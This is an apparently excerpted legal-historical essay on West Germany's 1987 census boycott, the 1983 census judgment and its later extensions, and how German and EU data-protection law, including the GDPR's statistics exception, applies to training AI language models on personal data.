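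The federal commissioner, Alfred Einwag, found similar faults in the national file, which held about 21,000 names. That total covers everyone in the file, so it is not a count of boycotters. According to Frohman, more than half were there for minor property damage, including cutting the numbers off census booklets, and Einwag concluded that about three-quarters of the names should not have been entered without further evidence. The federal government later told the Bundestag that officials had deleted census-related entries from APIS and from NADIS, the intelligence services' index.

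The police files on the boycott resemble the official records of protest that the Federal Constitutional Court warned about in 1983. But the police compiled them by watching the protest, so the files do not show that anyone misused a census form.

### How many people refused

The figures quoted for the boycott measure different things at different times. The one that sounds largest comes from *Volkszählung 1987* (1988), an assessment by the Humanistische Union, which opposed the census. It reports that over a million people had still not returned their forms.

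| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | People who said shortly before census day that they would not take part | Bundesregierung |
| Over 98% | Participation nationwide by early 1988 | Bundesregierung |
| 3–9% | Forms outstanding in the three city-states at the end of 1987 | Bundesregierung |
| Over 1 million | People who had not returned a form by early 1988 | Humanistische Union |
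| Under 1% | People still boycotting in most cities by spring 1988 | Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung |
| Nearly 100% | Everyone counted, including people added from the register | Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, reporting the interior minister's claim |

The government and its opponents disagreed less about the size of the shortfall than they seemed to. In West Germany, which had about 61 million people, a shortfall of just under 2 per cent is a little over a million. In the city-state of Hamburg, the government put outstanding forms at about 9 per cent, or some 144,000 people in a population of 1.6 million, and the opponents counted 150,000. The shortfall was about 4 to 6 per cent in Bremen and 3 per cent in West Berlin, the other two city-states, but only a few in a thousand in Bavaria.

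A missing form did not always mean a refusal. In Wiesbaden, 15 per cent of forms had not come back by mid-September despite repeated reminders, but another 10 per cent of residents had not yet received a form, according to the Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung und die Probleme der Begleitforschung* (1988). Other people were on holiday or had moved.

Much of the refusal also gave way under pressure. In Freiburg, a university town, the census office sent orders to 11,630 people in mid-August, about 18 per cent of those who had to answer. By mid-September 6,000 were still refusing, and by mid-November 2,800. *Volkszählung und »innere Sicherheit«* (1988), a pro-boycott article from the Humanistische Union, reports these numbers and concludes that outright refusal had suffered a defeat. (The article puts the last group at under 3 per cent, but the August figures imply about 4.) The rate of under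 1 per cent in spring 1988 therefore counts only people who had withstood reminders and threats of fines, a much smaller group than those who had at first left the form unanswered.

Officials then closed most of the remaining gap by counting refusers from the register, as the law allowed. This let the interior minister, Friedrich Zimmermann, claim that nearly 100 per cent had taken part. By early 1988 officials had done this for far fewer than 1 per cent of the forms that had reached the statistical offices, but the big cities had yet to deliver many of theirs. People counted this way were included in the population figure but not in the statistics on jobs, rents or journeys to work. The boycott could therefore damage those statistics but do little to the population figure.

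Nobody knows how many people lied. The Bundesregierung reported that the forms reaching the Land offices were as good as those of 1970, and that it had found no sign of deliberate falsification on any notable scale. But municipal staff had already corrected many of those forms, often by telephoning the household. Opponents cited reports that 40 to 60 per cent of the forms posted in the larger cities of Baden-Württemberg were wrong or incomplete. That figure does not measure sabotage either, since a form counted as faulty if, for instance, a parent had left out a child's marital status. The balance sheet's estimate of an overall error above 25 per cent is weaker still, because it combines missing forms and wrong answers with two years of people moving house, which affects every census.

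Data protection rules made well-planned false answers almost impossible to detect. The law allowed a check survey of only 0.2 per cent of respondents and excluded religion, livelihood and training from it. The government's scientific advisers wanted to compare individual census answers with later interviews, but data protection rules prevented this too. For the same reason, there is little evidence for the boycotters' claims of mass evasion. The Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief an alle diejenigen, die sich nicht ohne weiteres »volkszählen« ließen* (1988), an open letter from civil rights campaigners dated November 1987, put the dissenting minority at well over 10 per cent and claimed that millions had made their answers worthless, but gave no count. It also advised people to let the boycott fade out.

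### What the surveys found

The government also paid for research into why people took part or refused. Sociologists in Cologne carried out five separate surveys and a panel study that questioned the same people three times. For the second round, they re-interviewed 1,403 people in June and July 1987, just after the census (Gräf, Kühnel and Scheuch 1987, *Attitude to the Census*).

In the team's interim findings from July, 84 per cent of Green voters viewed the census negatively, as did 49 per cent of Social Democrats, 32 per cent of liberals and 22 per cent of conservatives. Weighted by group size, that is about 40 per cent of respondents who named a party. The Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time* reported that about 40 per cent of people in Stuttgart had already not fully cooperated with trial counts in 1986.

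Yet fewer than 2 per cent of forms were missing. The researchers found that a critical attitude did not necessarily lead to a boycott, and that the threat of penalties made people more willing to take part. Refusals rose as census day approached, which the researchers attributed to the campaign. Even among supporters of the census, 55.8 per cent opposed fining people who boycotted it. Participation is therefore a poor measure of consent, but the 40 per cent is an equally poor measure of how many people would have refused if there had been no penalty, because many who dislike a form fill it in anyway.

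The study's panel probably contains too few committed boycotters, because people had to agree to each further interview, and someone determined to tell the state nothing may also have refused to talk to a government-funded researcher. The Humanistische Union's reviewers objected that the team had treated the questions as trivial from the start and asked nothing about breaches of data protection. That criticism is fair, but it does not undermine the finding about fines, which was awkward for a government that credited its success to persuasion.

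### Whether the authorities kept the safeguards

*Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, an official brochure, promised that the new law met the Court's demands "scrupulously and in full". Afterwards the federal government reported that the census offices had put the rules into practice. It added that the commissioners had helped to draw up the instructions and that the administrative courts had, with few exceptions, found the offices' conduct lawful.

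Frohman concludes, on the contrary, that officials "widely, and intentionally, ignored" the safeguards. He relies on the reports of the commissioners for Baden-Württemberg and Hamburg, so his evidence is strong for those two Länder and thinner for the other nine. The opponents' balance sheet adds examples from elsewhere. In Bavaria and Lower Saxony, mayors and heads of public order offices ran census offices, although the law was meant to separate the two. Some officials still helped out in their normal jobs during the census, for example at weddings. According to the balance sheet, one large city kept its census file on a municipal computer alongside other administrative data and used only one of six available layers of password protection. Its author had received a description of how to get in but decided not to try.

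Part of the disagreement was over what the rules required. Leuze criticised offices that borrowed staff from other departments a day at a time, but the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg explicitly disagreed and allowed it. A Bavarian court held that the ban on census takers working in their own neighbourhood covered only the same building or plot and the plots next to it, so under that reading an office could send a census taker who lived three doors away.

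There is better evidence that the safeguards worked at the Land statistical offices. In their review five years later, the statisticians complained at length about having to keep names in separate rooms and destroy the originals so early that they could no longer check doubtful results. These complaints suggest that they followed the rules. The safeguards seem to have failed mostly in the municipalities, where officials knew the people they were counting and had other powers over them.

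### What the courts decided

Objectors took their cases to the administrative courts, and nearly all of them lost. Every higher administrative court that ruled on the new law upheld it. The Constitutional Court issued its first decision on 26 May, the day after census day. By December a three-judge chamber, which decides whether a complaint deserves a full hearing, had turned down nine complaints.

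The chamber held that a full count was still proportionate, that parliament did not have to make answers voluntary, and that the number of questions was acceptable. It found the safeguards adequate and did not accept that people could easily be re-identified from the records. It also held that municipalities could let other departments collect fines from refusers without violating informational self-determination.

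The lower courts mostly refused to halt proceedings against individuals. The higher administrative court in Münster held that, even if the law's constitutionality was in doubt, a person's claim to interim protection had to wait because the state needed complete figures for a single day. In April 1983 the Constitutional Court had weighed the same interests and reached the opposite conclusion. A court in Koblenz rejected the argument that a future dictatorship might misuse the data, ruling that political upheavals conceivable only in theory could not make the law unconstitutional.

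Some judges gave the objections little attention. The administrative court in Freiburg rejected 1,000 applications in ten days in identically worded decisions, according to the Humanistische Union. Applicants occasionally won on a specific defect, such as when the town hall and the census office were obviously the same office, or when a census taker lived next door. The right established in 1983 thus still helped people whose own office had broken the rules, but no longer anyone who objected to the census itself.

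### What the count corrected in Berlin

West Berlin shows why the government wanted a census. According to Frohman, who takes his figures from the newspaper *Die Zeit*, the city's registers listed 1,881,000 residents, about 133,000 fewer than the census found. He gives the census count as 2,041,000, but this must be a misprint for 2,014,000, the sum of the other two figures. His comparison with 1970 supports the correction, since the city had lost 241,000 people according to the registers and 108,000 according to the census, which is also a difference of 133,000.

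So the registers had missed about 7 per cent of the people the census found. For the country as a whole, statisticians had expected the registers to count too many people. Errors in either direction affect a city's income. City officials calculated in 1988 that each uncounted resident would cost them 3,000 marks in federal funds. At that rate, a gap the size of Berlin's would cost about 400 million marks. The cost of a successful boycott would have fallen largely on the big cities where the boycotters lived.

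The Greens did not dispute that better figures were possible, but they argued in their pamphlet *Nur Schafe werden gezählt* ("Only sheep are counted") that better statistics could not produce better policy while officials alone decided what to ask. A survey records the rent people pay, for example, but not how they want to live. The Greens wanted citizens to have a say in planning and access to the administration's documents. Their argument has some force against a planner who treats census tables as conclusive, but even planners working with full public participation need to know whether a city has 1.88 or 2.01 million residents.

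### Why the first census stopped and the second did not

The boycott groups did not bring the case that stopped the 1983 census, so it would be misleading to say that the first boycott worked and the second failed. It is more useful to compare the conditions in 1983 and 1987.

The most important difference from 1983 was the law. The earlier objectors could point to § 9, but Parliament had since removed it, so most lawyers considered the new law constitutional. Timing also mattered, because the 1983 complaints led to an order before the count, whereas the first decision in 1987 came a day after census day and went against the complainants.

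Support also narrowed. The 1983 challenge had drawn liberals and conservatives, but the 1987 boycott was mostly a movement of students, the educated middle class and the alternative left. Otto Schily, a prominent Green who had strongly supported the first boycott, opposed the second. The unions stayed out, apart from isolated local resolutions. The Greens' coordinator in North Rhine-Westphalia blamed the movement's focus on a single issue, since most people cared about the census but not about the surveillance state in general.

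Wirsching attributes the weaker support to a change in society, as West Germans came to see new technology as a solution to economic problems and a means of self-fulfilment. The Cologne interviews suggest that this is at most a partial explanation, because 37 per cent of people with a positive attitude to technology still disliked the census. The surveys better fit a simpler explanation, that many people outside the left still disliked the census in 1987, but the Court had by then answered their main objection and refusing had become a clear breach of the law, punishable by a fine.

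The state no longer needed everyone's cooperation for the basic count. With the register lists, the statistical offices knew who had not answered, could send each of them a demand, and could count those who never complied. In 1992 the offices concluded that nobody could count a large city's population without such lists.

The boycott had lasting effects, though they are hard to separate from those of the ruling. The hostility of 1987 was one reason officials looked for another method. Germany's next census, in 2011, took most of its basic data from registers and surveyed only a sample of households. The campaigners' open letter had predicted that politicians would not risk another such count and might turn to more troubling ways of getting data. Whether registers are more troubling is debatable, but they give people much less opportunity to refuse.

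### Whether the protest influenced the Court

Frohman argues that the judges of 1983 largely adopted the protesters' and complainants' account of how computers discipline people. Both groups did hold that the danger came from linking files, and that people who feel watched begin to conform.

Similar reasoning does not prove influence, however, and the ideas were older than the boycott. Wilhelm Steinmüller and his colleagues had proposed a right of this kind in a report for the interior ministry in 1971. Ernst Benda, who presided over the senate that decided the case, had published an essay in 1974 on how the spread of personal information was eroding the private sphere. He was a former conservative interior minister, and he had formed his view before anyone called for a boycott. Frohman himself writes that the ruling reflected Benda's earlier arguments, and calls his vote to postpone the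 census the deciding one. (With five votes against three, the same could be said of each judge in the majority.)

The protest probably mattered more to whether and when the Court intervened. The many complaints and petitions showed the judges that the dispute concerned the wider public. The judges also expected a census of doubtful legality to yield unreliable figures, which would happen only if many people distrusted it. Their legal reasoning therefore treated public resistance as a fact about how well the census would work.

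The second boycott is a rough test of whether a boycott's size influenced the Court. It had at least twice as many groups as the first, but the new census law did not have the defects of § 9 of the earlier law, and the Court did not accept the complaints for a full hearing.

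## Checking which rules bind the state today and which bind companies

The rules from the 1983 census judgment still bind German authorities, and the Federal Constitutional Court has extended them, mostly in cases about the police and the intelligence services. Companies that handle personal data are subject mainly to European Union law, and the 1983 judgment applies to them only indirectly. Someone who cites the judgment against an AI company can therefore describe it correctly but be wrong about which law applies.

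### How the Court extended the rules to the police and intelligence services

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police forces used electronic profiling to look for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. In electronic profiling, the police demand files from other bodies and a computer picks out everyone who fits a set of criteria. Here the criteria were men aged 18 to 40 who had been students, were Muslim, and came from a list of mainly Muslim countries. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), registration offices, universities and the Central Register of Foreigners handed over about 5.2 million records in North Rhine-Westphalia alone, of which 11,004 matched. The Federal Criminal Police received almost 32,000 records nationwide and compared them with other lists, such as one of people with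 pilot's licences, but the search identified no sleepers.

A Moroccan student in Duisburg challenged the local court order behind the search and won. The Constitutional Court upheld the police statute but ruled that the lower courts had misread it. Profiling intrudes so deeply that the police may use it only against a specific danger. Facts must indicate, for instance, that somebody is preparing an attack. A general threat like the one after 11 September is not enough, and even a new statute could not authorize profiling on that basis.

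The judges followed the 1983 reasoning that harmless data can become revealing once someone links it. They also considered that the people searched had given no cause for suspicion, that the police had to notify only some of them, and that the search could stigmatise Muslims. They found that the search had certainly restricted the rights of the roughly 11,000 people whose records matched, but counted all 5.2 million people searched when assessing how serious the restriction was.

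They accepted that a measure can be suitable for its aim even if it produces useful information in only a few cases. A person who objects to an AI search because it seldom finds anyone will therefore do better to argue that its burden outweighs its benefit.

In February 2008 the Court ruled on a law that let North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence service secretly break into computers. The judges thought informational self-determination gave too little protection here, because whoever gets into a computer or phone can see a large part of its owner's life at once. They recognised a further right, to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, and voided the provision. The state may now secretly enter a computer only if facts point to a specific danger to an interest of overriding importance, such as someone's life, and in principle only with a judge's permission.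 The right does little to restrict an agency that analyses data it already holds.

The March 2010 ruling concerned a statute that required telephone and internet companies to keep records for six months of who had contacted whom, when and, for mobile phones, from where. The companies held the data, but the judges treated the storage as an intrusion by the state because the state had ordered it. They tested the statute against the secrecy of telecommunications, which the Court regards as a special form of informational self-determination. They voided the statute because its rules on data security, later use and transparency were too weak, but they did not hold that storing everybody's data without suspicion always violates the constitution.

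The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on EU law, took a stricter view in September 2022, ruling that Germany could not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data as a general measure against crime. A German authority that relied on what the German judges had left open in 2010 would break EU law, even though it read the constitution correctly.

In April 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the powers of the Federal Criminal Police and turned purpose limitation into a practical test. An authority generally needs no new justification while it uses data for the same task and to protect the same interests as before. If it wants to use the data for something else, or pass it to another authority, the court asks whether the constitution would let the state collect that data again for the new purpose by an equally intrusive method.

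If the police bug a flat to prevent a bombing and hear a resident talk about shoplifting, they may not use the recording to investigate the shoplifting, because they could never have bugged the flat for that. Even when the new purpose is serious enough, the police need a statute that permits the change, and the data must give them a specific lead. The Court built on this test in 2023 when it ruled on police software that searches linked databases.

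### What the census judgment of 2018 confirmed

Berlin and Hamburg brought the next major census case because the 2011 census had found fewer residents than expected, which cost them millions in federal funding (DW, *Berlin, Hamburg lose court battle over census*, 2018).

For this register-based census, the statistical offices had interviewed about 10 per cent of the population to correct errors in the civil registers. They knew from a test in 2001 to 2003 that 4.1 per cent of register entries nationwide were for people who did not live at the address, and that the registers missed 1.7 per cent of residents. In Berlin the figures were 8.1 and 2.7 per cent. The cities objected that the offices corrected such errors differently in municipalities with fewer than 10,000 residents, and that the duty to delete the records made it harder to challenge the result in court.

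In *Vorschriften über den Zensus 2011 verfassungsgemäß* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld all the provisions the cities had challenged. It restated the 1983 rules on statistics and said that the strictness of the safeguards must depend on the kind and amount of data, its conceivable uses, the reason for collecting it, the people affected and the risk of misuse. A critic of a new government system therefore has to show how serious the intrusion is before arguing that a safeguard is too weak.

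The judges also described how administrative courts had extended the 1983 ban on using census answers to correct the civil register. Those courts had concluded that a city contesting its population figure may not compare the census records with its register either, because that would return the data to the administration. Lawyers call this the *Rückspielverbot*, a ban on feeding data back. For the same reason, the city may not inspect records that still identify people. The rule protects residents from their city's administration, and the judges said cities must accept the resulting disadvantage.

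In 1983 the Court did not accept existing registers as a milder alternative to a full count, but in 2018 it upheld a census built on them. The earlier judgment had allowed for this by telling parliament to review its methods, and parliament had since passed a law to test the register-based method. The cities brought the 2018 case, and most of it concerned how the state counts residents and treats municipalities. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence of how the Court would answer a resident who objected to the linking of registers itself.

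The Federal Statistical Office continued preparing the next census, then planned for 2021, as it announced in *Federal Constitutional Court declares 2011 Census constitutional* (Destatis, 2018). Opponents tried to stop a trial delivery of register data. In *Antrag auf einstweilige Aussetzung der Pilotlieferung gem § 9a ZensVorbG 2021 erfolglos* (2019), the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the law temporarily, reasoning that merely storing data does not usually justify doing so. The court took into account that the statute limited what the data could be used for and required secrecy and security, and found it at least plausible that stopping the delivery would endanger the census.

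This does not contradict the order that stopped the census in April 1983, since the 2018 law did not allow the transfers that § 9 had allowed. But objectors can no longer expect a court to halt a government database because of its size alone. The census finally took place in 2022 and, according to the collection *Digitale Transformationen am Beispiel des Zensus*, did not draw the protest or the wave of lawsuits seen in 1983.

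### How the right works against a company

The 1983 census judgment dealt only with data that the state demands from citizens. The Federal Constitutional Court gave its fullest account of how the right to informational self-determination applies between private parties in *Right to be forgotten I* (2019). The case was brought by a man who had received a life sentence for shooting two people dead on a yacht in 1981. *Der Spiegel* had named him in three articles, which its publisher put in a free online archive in 1999. After his release in 2002, the articles appeared near the top of the results when people searched for his name online. He sued the publisher, lost in Germany's highest civil court and won in the Constitutional Court, which sent the case back.

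The man could not bring a constitutional complaint against the publisher, because fundamental rights generally bind only the state. He had to sue under ordinary civil law. Parts of that law are worded so generally that a judge must interpret them, and the judge has to do so in light of both sides' fundamental rights. German lawyers call this the indirect effect of fundamental rights. If the judge neglects one side's rights, that side can challenge the judgment in the Constitutional Court.

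Because the right binds companies only indirectly, a claimant cannot make the same demands of them as of the state. When the state collects, stores, uses or passes on data, each step is a separate restriction of the right and needs a statute that ties it to a purpose. Companies have rights of their own, such as the freedom to gather and use information for their own ends, "including for changing purposes". Courts therefore balance the two sides' rights case by case, and companies have no general duty to justify themselves. The German constitution thus does not generally impose purpose limitation on companies, which must observe it under the GDPR.

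The judges allowed for exceptions. They noted that people can hardly use basic services without giving companies their data, and that companies can recombine the data "by means of incomprehensible algorithms". Where a private company is as dominant as the state, or provides the framework for public communication, its duties can come close to the state's or even equal them. Courts should also consider whether people can avoid the situation, how unequal the parties are and how important the service is to society. Under these criteria, an AI service that people need to apply for jobs or loans would be more likely to face strict duties than one they can easily do without.

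The Court included private relationships in its headnotes, so lower courts will take its account of them seriously. But the judges did not need that account to decide the case. They held that informational self-determination was not relevant to the man's complaint, which was about articles that anyone, including him, could read. A separate branch of the right of personality covers published statements about a person. Informational self-determination mainly protects people from having data used in ways they cannot see to assign them traits, types or profiles that affect their chances in life.

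An AI system can raise either problem, depending on what it does. A chatbot that repeats an old newspaper report about a named man resembles the archive, while software that secretly scores him as a credit risk is much closer to what the judges feared in 1983.

### When EU rights replace German ones

On the day it decided the yacht case, the Court also ruled on a complaint about a search engine. In 2010 the broadcaster NDR had shown a programme accusing a company's managing director of treating an employee unfairly. The programme's transcript, titled "The dirty practices of employers", came up when people searched for her name. She asked Google to remove the link, and a court in Celle rejected her claim.

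The judges did not apply the German constitution because EU data protection law fully determines what personal data a search engine may list, according to a press release from the Federal Constitutional Court (2019). Such rules must work the same way in every member state, so national courts must apply them in light of the same rights, those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8, and these rights also apply in disputes between private parties.

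The yacht case came out differently because the GDPR leaves it to member states to balance data protection against press freedom. Where EU law gives states this choice, the Court applies mainly the German constitution. It presumes that German rights also meet the Charter's standard, but a party can rebut this with specific evidence, such as a Court of Justice ruling that requires stronger protection.

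The 1983 right therefore does not directly decide cases involving most AI companies. The GDPR's general conditions for processing personal data apply uniformly across the EU, including the legitimate interests on which developers often rely when they train models. A person who objects to the use of their data in training can expect courts to apply the GDPR and the Charter, with the Court of Justice as the final interpreter. German judges can refer questions to the Court of Justice, but a private person cannot bring a constitutional complaint there, which is one reason the Constitutional Court decided in 2019 to apply the Charter itself. The Constitutional Court would return to German rights only if EU protection fell below the level it considers indispensable, and it found that this had not happened.

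The managing director lost because of the broadcaster's freedom of expression and the public's interest in the information. The judges held that the search engine's economic interests alone were in principle not weighty enough to limit her protection. Developers of AI models also point to benefits for others, so the weight those benefits deserve matters more than the developers' profits. However, the case concerned a link to one broadcast, and it does not show how to weigh a model trained on millions of texts.

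### What the GDPR took over and what it left out

Much of the 1983 judgment has a counterpart in the GDPR. Controllers must collect data for specified purposes, may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes, and may process only what is necessary (data minimisation). People have rights to information and, in many cases, deletion. Each member state must have an independent supervisory authority, which can fine companies. The GDPR goes further than the 1983 ruling in that these duties apply to companies as well as authorities. It also treats later use of data for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards, and not only when a statistical office uses the data.

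The German lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *German Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), judgment of 15 December 1983*, writes that lawyers still regularly use the judgment as a benchmark when they apply the GDPR, and poklaszlo credits it with a lasting influence on data protection law. The GDPR contains similar principles, but it is harder to show that they came from the judgment. Sweden had passed the first national data protection act in 1973, and the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 already required that personal data be stored for specified purposes.

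The GDPR does not require a specific statute before each use. It offers six grounds, and a controller needs only one:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a public task
- a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh

Of the GDPR's legal bases for processing personal data, only legal obligation and public task must rest on a law, and one law can cover many operations. A German authority still needs a statute clear enough to satisfy the Constitutional Court, because the GDPR lets member states set more specific rules for public tasks. A company can rely on legitimate interests even if parliament has never considered the matter.

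Under the 1983 census ruling, parliament publicly weighs the public interest against the individual's before anyone collects data. Under the GDPR, a company relying on legitimate interests weighs the interests itself, and a supervisory authority or court may check the result afterwards. Arguing that a developer acted unlawfully because no statute authorised its training data mistakenly applies the 1983 requirement to a company.

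### Whether individual control is the right foundation

Several scholars think the law should not start from the individual's control over data. Hans Peter Bull, West Germany's first federal data protection commissioner, asked in the title of a 2009 book whether informational self-determination was a vision or an illusion. Karl-Heinz Ladeur asked in an article the same year whether the right was a legal misconstruction. Albers, who calls the 1983 judgment revolutionary, has long objected to treating data as a thing a person holds, because data becomes information only when somebody interprets it in a particular setting, and nobody can own or control what other people conclude.

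Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that companies collect data largely because it shows how people resemble one another, so one person's data affects others. Suppose thousands of customers let a shop analyse their purchases, and the shop learns which purchases tend to precede a divorce. It can then guess that another customer's marriage is failing, although she never agreed to the analysis. Giving each customer more control over their own data would not help her much.

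The critics also say that the law relies too much on consent, because nobody can read every privacy notice and refusing often means doing without the service. In 2019 the Court said much the same about basic services, so it does not dispute these facts.

Most of this criticism applies to a version of the right that the Federal Constitutional Court rejected in 1983. The court denied that people own their data, and it valued the right partly for the sake of the common good. The judgment also does not depend on consent. Nobody asked residents whether they agreed to the census, and the statute and its safeguards protected them.

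The Court has also considered effects on groups. In the profiling case, it took into account the millions of people whose records the police had merely received, as well as the stigma for Muslims as a community. In 2019, it said that between private parties, the right to informational self-determination gives people substantial influence over how their data is used, but not a "general, let alone an unconditional, right" to determine that use.

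Viljoen's argument is harder to answer from the text. The 1983 right covers data about an identified or identifiable person, and anyone who challenges a statute directly must show that it affects them individually, presently and directly. The customer in the example could object to the shop's use of her own purchases, but hardly to its use of everyone else's, from which it learned the pattern. The judges' remarks about the common good explain why the right matters to society, but they do not let anyone sue on society's behalf.

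### Working out which rule applies

To find out whether a rule from 1983 applies to a particular use of data, a reader can ask four questions:

1. Who decides why and how to use the data? The German constitution directly binds authorities and companies in which the state holds the majority. It affects other companies indirectly, if at all.
2. Has the state ordered anyone to supply or store the data? If so, the order needs a clear and proportionate statute, even if a private company carries it out.
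3. Does the provision that decides the case leave Germany a choice? The answer depends on that provision and its context. The general field of law does not settle it, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 27 April 2021* (2021), so it is not enough to say that data protection is an EU matter.
4. Which court has the last word on the rights involved? For German rights it is the Constitutional Court, and for the Charter it is the Court of Justice.

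The answers for some typical cases are:

| Use of data | Does the state compel it? | Rights that mainly apply | Last word on those rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical office takes a census | Yes | German constitution | Constitutional Court |
| Police search linked files | Yes, where people had to supply the data | German constitution | Constitutional Court |
| Law makes phone companies store traffic data | Yes, through the companies | German constitution and EU Charter | Each court for its own text |
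| Newspaper keeps an online archive | No | German constitution, indirectly | Constitutional Court |
| Company trains a model on web text | No | EU Charter, through the GDPR | Court of Justice |

Some projects fall under both sets of rules. Suppose a ministry hires an AI company to sort applications for housing benefit. The ministry compelled the applicants to supply the data, so it needs a statute that covers this use, and the company may process the files only on the ministry's instructions. If the company then trains a product for other customers on the same files, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. The ministry would also need legal authority to give the company the files for that purpose, and the rules of 1983 apply in full to that step.

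## Deciding whether model training resembles a census or a file on individuals

Some developers of AI models compare training with statistics. If the comparison holds, the 1983 judgment supports their position, because the Federal Constitutional Court let the state collect data for statistics without a fixed purpose. Otherwise, the better guide is the stricter rules for files on named people, which require a precise purpose before anyone collects data. The judgment applies to private developers only indirectly, but the GDPR binds them and has a similar exception for statistics.

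### What training has in common with a census

In July 2025 BfDI (2025), the office of Germany's federal data protection commissioner, opened a public consultation on language models, warning that they can reproduce personal information from their training data. The industry associations replied with the comparison to statistics. In Bitkom's *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), the association of digital companies insisted that models are not databases and that developers train them to grasp patterns and structures. The internet industry's association, eco, likened the use of a trained model to the use of anonymised data, because the model usually has no further access to the raw text. (It also wrote that models' outputs contain no personal information, which is hard to square with a chatbot that will tell anyone a politician's date of birth.)

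The associations have a point about purpose. Like a census office, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance, since customers may ask the model to translate a letter, explain a tax form or write software.

Developers also have little interest in any one person. If the training text includes a forum post about a broken boiler, the developer wants the model to learn how people describe boilers, and it makes no difference who wrote the post. The judges relied on the same lack of interest in individuals in 1983 when they let researchers receive census records without names or addresses.

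In its judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court also saw no harm to anyone's rights if a statistical office passed on data that it had already made anonymous or turned into statistics. If a trained model counts as a result of that kind, its developer could give it to anybody for any purpose. The Danish data protection authority took roughly this view in October 2023. According to the *Discussion Paper* (2024) from the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), it regards a model as the product of processing personal data, much like a statistical report that contains only aggregated figures.

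### Where the comparison breaks down

A statistical office can remove names after the count without losing anything from its tables, but in training text, names are part of the content. If a developer removed every name from the training text, the model could not name the author of *Faust*. Some respondents to the German consultation went further, arguing that a model needs some memorisation to work at all.

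Removing only the names of private people is difficult too. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026), Vyacheslav Bortnikov and Sarah Gosten of the federal commissioner's office point out that Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which developers split text. They conclude that one has to assume some personal data remains in a collection of that size, whatever the developer filters out.

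The conditions that the judges attached to statistics therefore fit training badly:

| Condition of 1983 | Census | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep names apart from the answers | The office stores them separately | Names stay in the running text |
| Delete names early | The office destroys the forms after the count | The developer may keep the text to train later models |
| Keep individual answers confidential | Only statisticians see them | Users can ask about what the text contained |
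| Produce results about groups | Tables | Mostly patterns, but also answers about named people |
| Collect only to support public tasks | Yes | Customers have purposes of their own |
| Check whether questions could stigmatise people | Parliament decides on each question | Nobody chose the questions, and the text mentions illnesses and convictions |

The Danish comparison with a statistical report has a related weakness. Before a statistical office publishes a table, its staff can look for cells that would reveal a person's information. If a village has one dentist, for example, they can leave out the average income of its dentists. This works because the table has a fixed number of cells, whereas nobody can check every answer a chatbot might give.

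The developer's lack of interest in individuals also does not determine whether training resembles a census or a file on individuals, because other people use the model too. A landlord who types a prospective tenant's name into a chatbot wants to know about that tenant in particular, so the judges' reason for allowing transfers to researchers does not apply.

General-purpose training does not meet the rules for files on individuals either, because its purposes are open. Under the 1983 judgment, those stricter rules also govern data that the state collects for both statistics and another purpose. A ministry that trained a general-purpose model on records it had compelled people to supply would therefore need a law that named the uses precisely, unless it had first made the records anonymous.

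Some model training is purely statistical, like a census. For example, a statistical office might train a model to estimate rents that tenants left blank on a form, keep the model inside the office and publish only district averages. Everyone who handled the individual answers would have a duty of confidentiality. Whether training resembles a census or a file on individuals therefore depends on what the developer builds and who can query it, not on the use of machine learning.

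### The GDPR's exception for statistics

Article 5 of the GDPR, which allows the reuse of data for statistics, also lets a controller keep them longer than it otherwise could. Article 89 makes both conditional on safeguards. Recital 162, a passage in the regulation's preamble that guides its interpretation, explains what counts as a statistical purpose. For the developer of a general-purpose model, these provisions amount to four conditions:

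1. The processing must be necessary for statistical surveys or for producing statistical results. Training is statistical in the mathematical sense, because the procedure estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. But a bank's credit score is statistical in that sense too, and on so broad a reading almost any machine learning would qualify. It is more natural to understand statistical results as figures that describe a population, which is not what a chatbot's developer sells.
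2. The result must be aggregate data and not personal data. Whether a model passes depends on how much personal data people can get out of it.
3. Nobody may use the result, or the personal data behind it, to support measures or decisions about "any particular natural person". Companies buy general-purpose models to sort job applications or summarise patients' files, among other things. The applicant need not appear in the training text, since the wording covers any person. A developer can forbid such uses in its terms of service, but it cannot enforce them once it has published the model's parameters.
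4. The controller must use as little personal data as possible, and none that identifies people if it can achieve its purpose without. A developer would have to show, for instance, that it had tried training on text with addresses and telephone numbers removed and that the model was worse for it.

The third condition is the hardest for developers to meet because better engineering does not help. Even a model that had memorised nothing about anyone would fail it if the developer trained the model to be sold for decisions about individuals. A developer can more plausibly invoke the exception for a narrow product, such as a tool that counts how often newspapers use certain words. But the exception deals with reuse and storage, so a company still needs a lawful ground to collect text from the web.

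### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The GDPR plainly covers the training text, users' inputs and the system's outputs. Whether it also covers the model's parameters is disputed. If the parameters contain personal data, a company that merely stores a copy of the model is processing that data, and people can in principle demand that the company correct or delete the data about them.

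In July 2024, the Hamburg authority concluded that a language model does not store personal data. It reasoned that a program splits a name such as Mia Müller into fragments like "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that the model holds only numbers for how such fragments relate, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". The Court of Justice had treated identifiers such as internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the authority argued that, unlike a fragment of a word, each of those points to one person or to something that belongs to them. It also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key turns the numbers back into the full training text.

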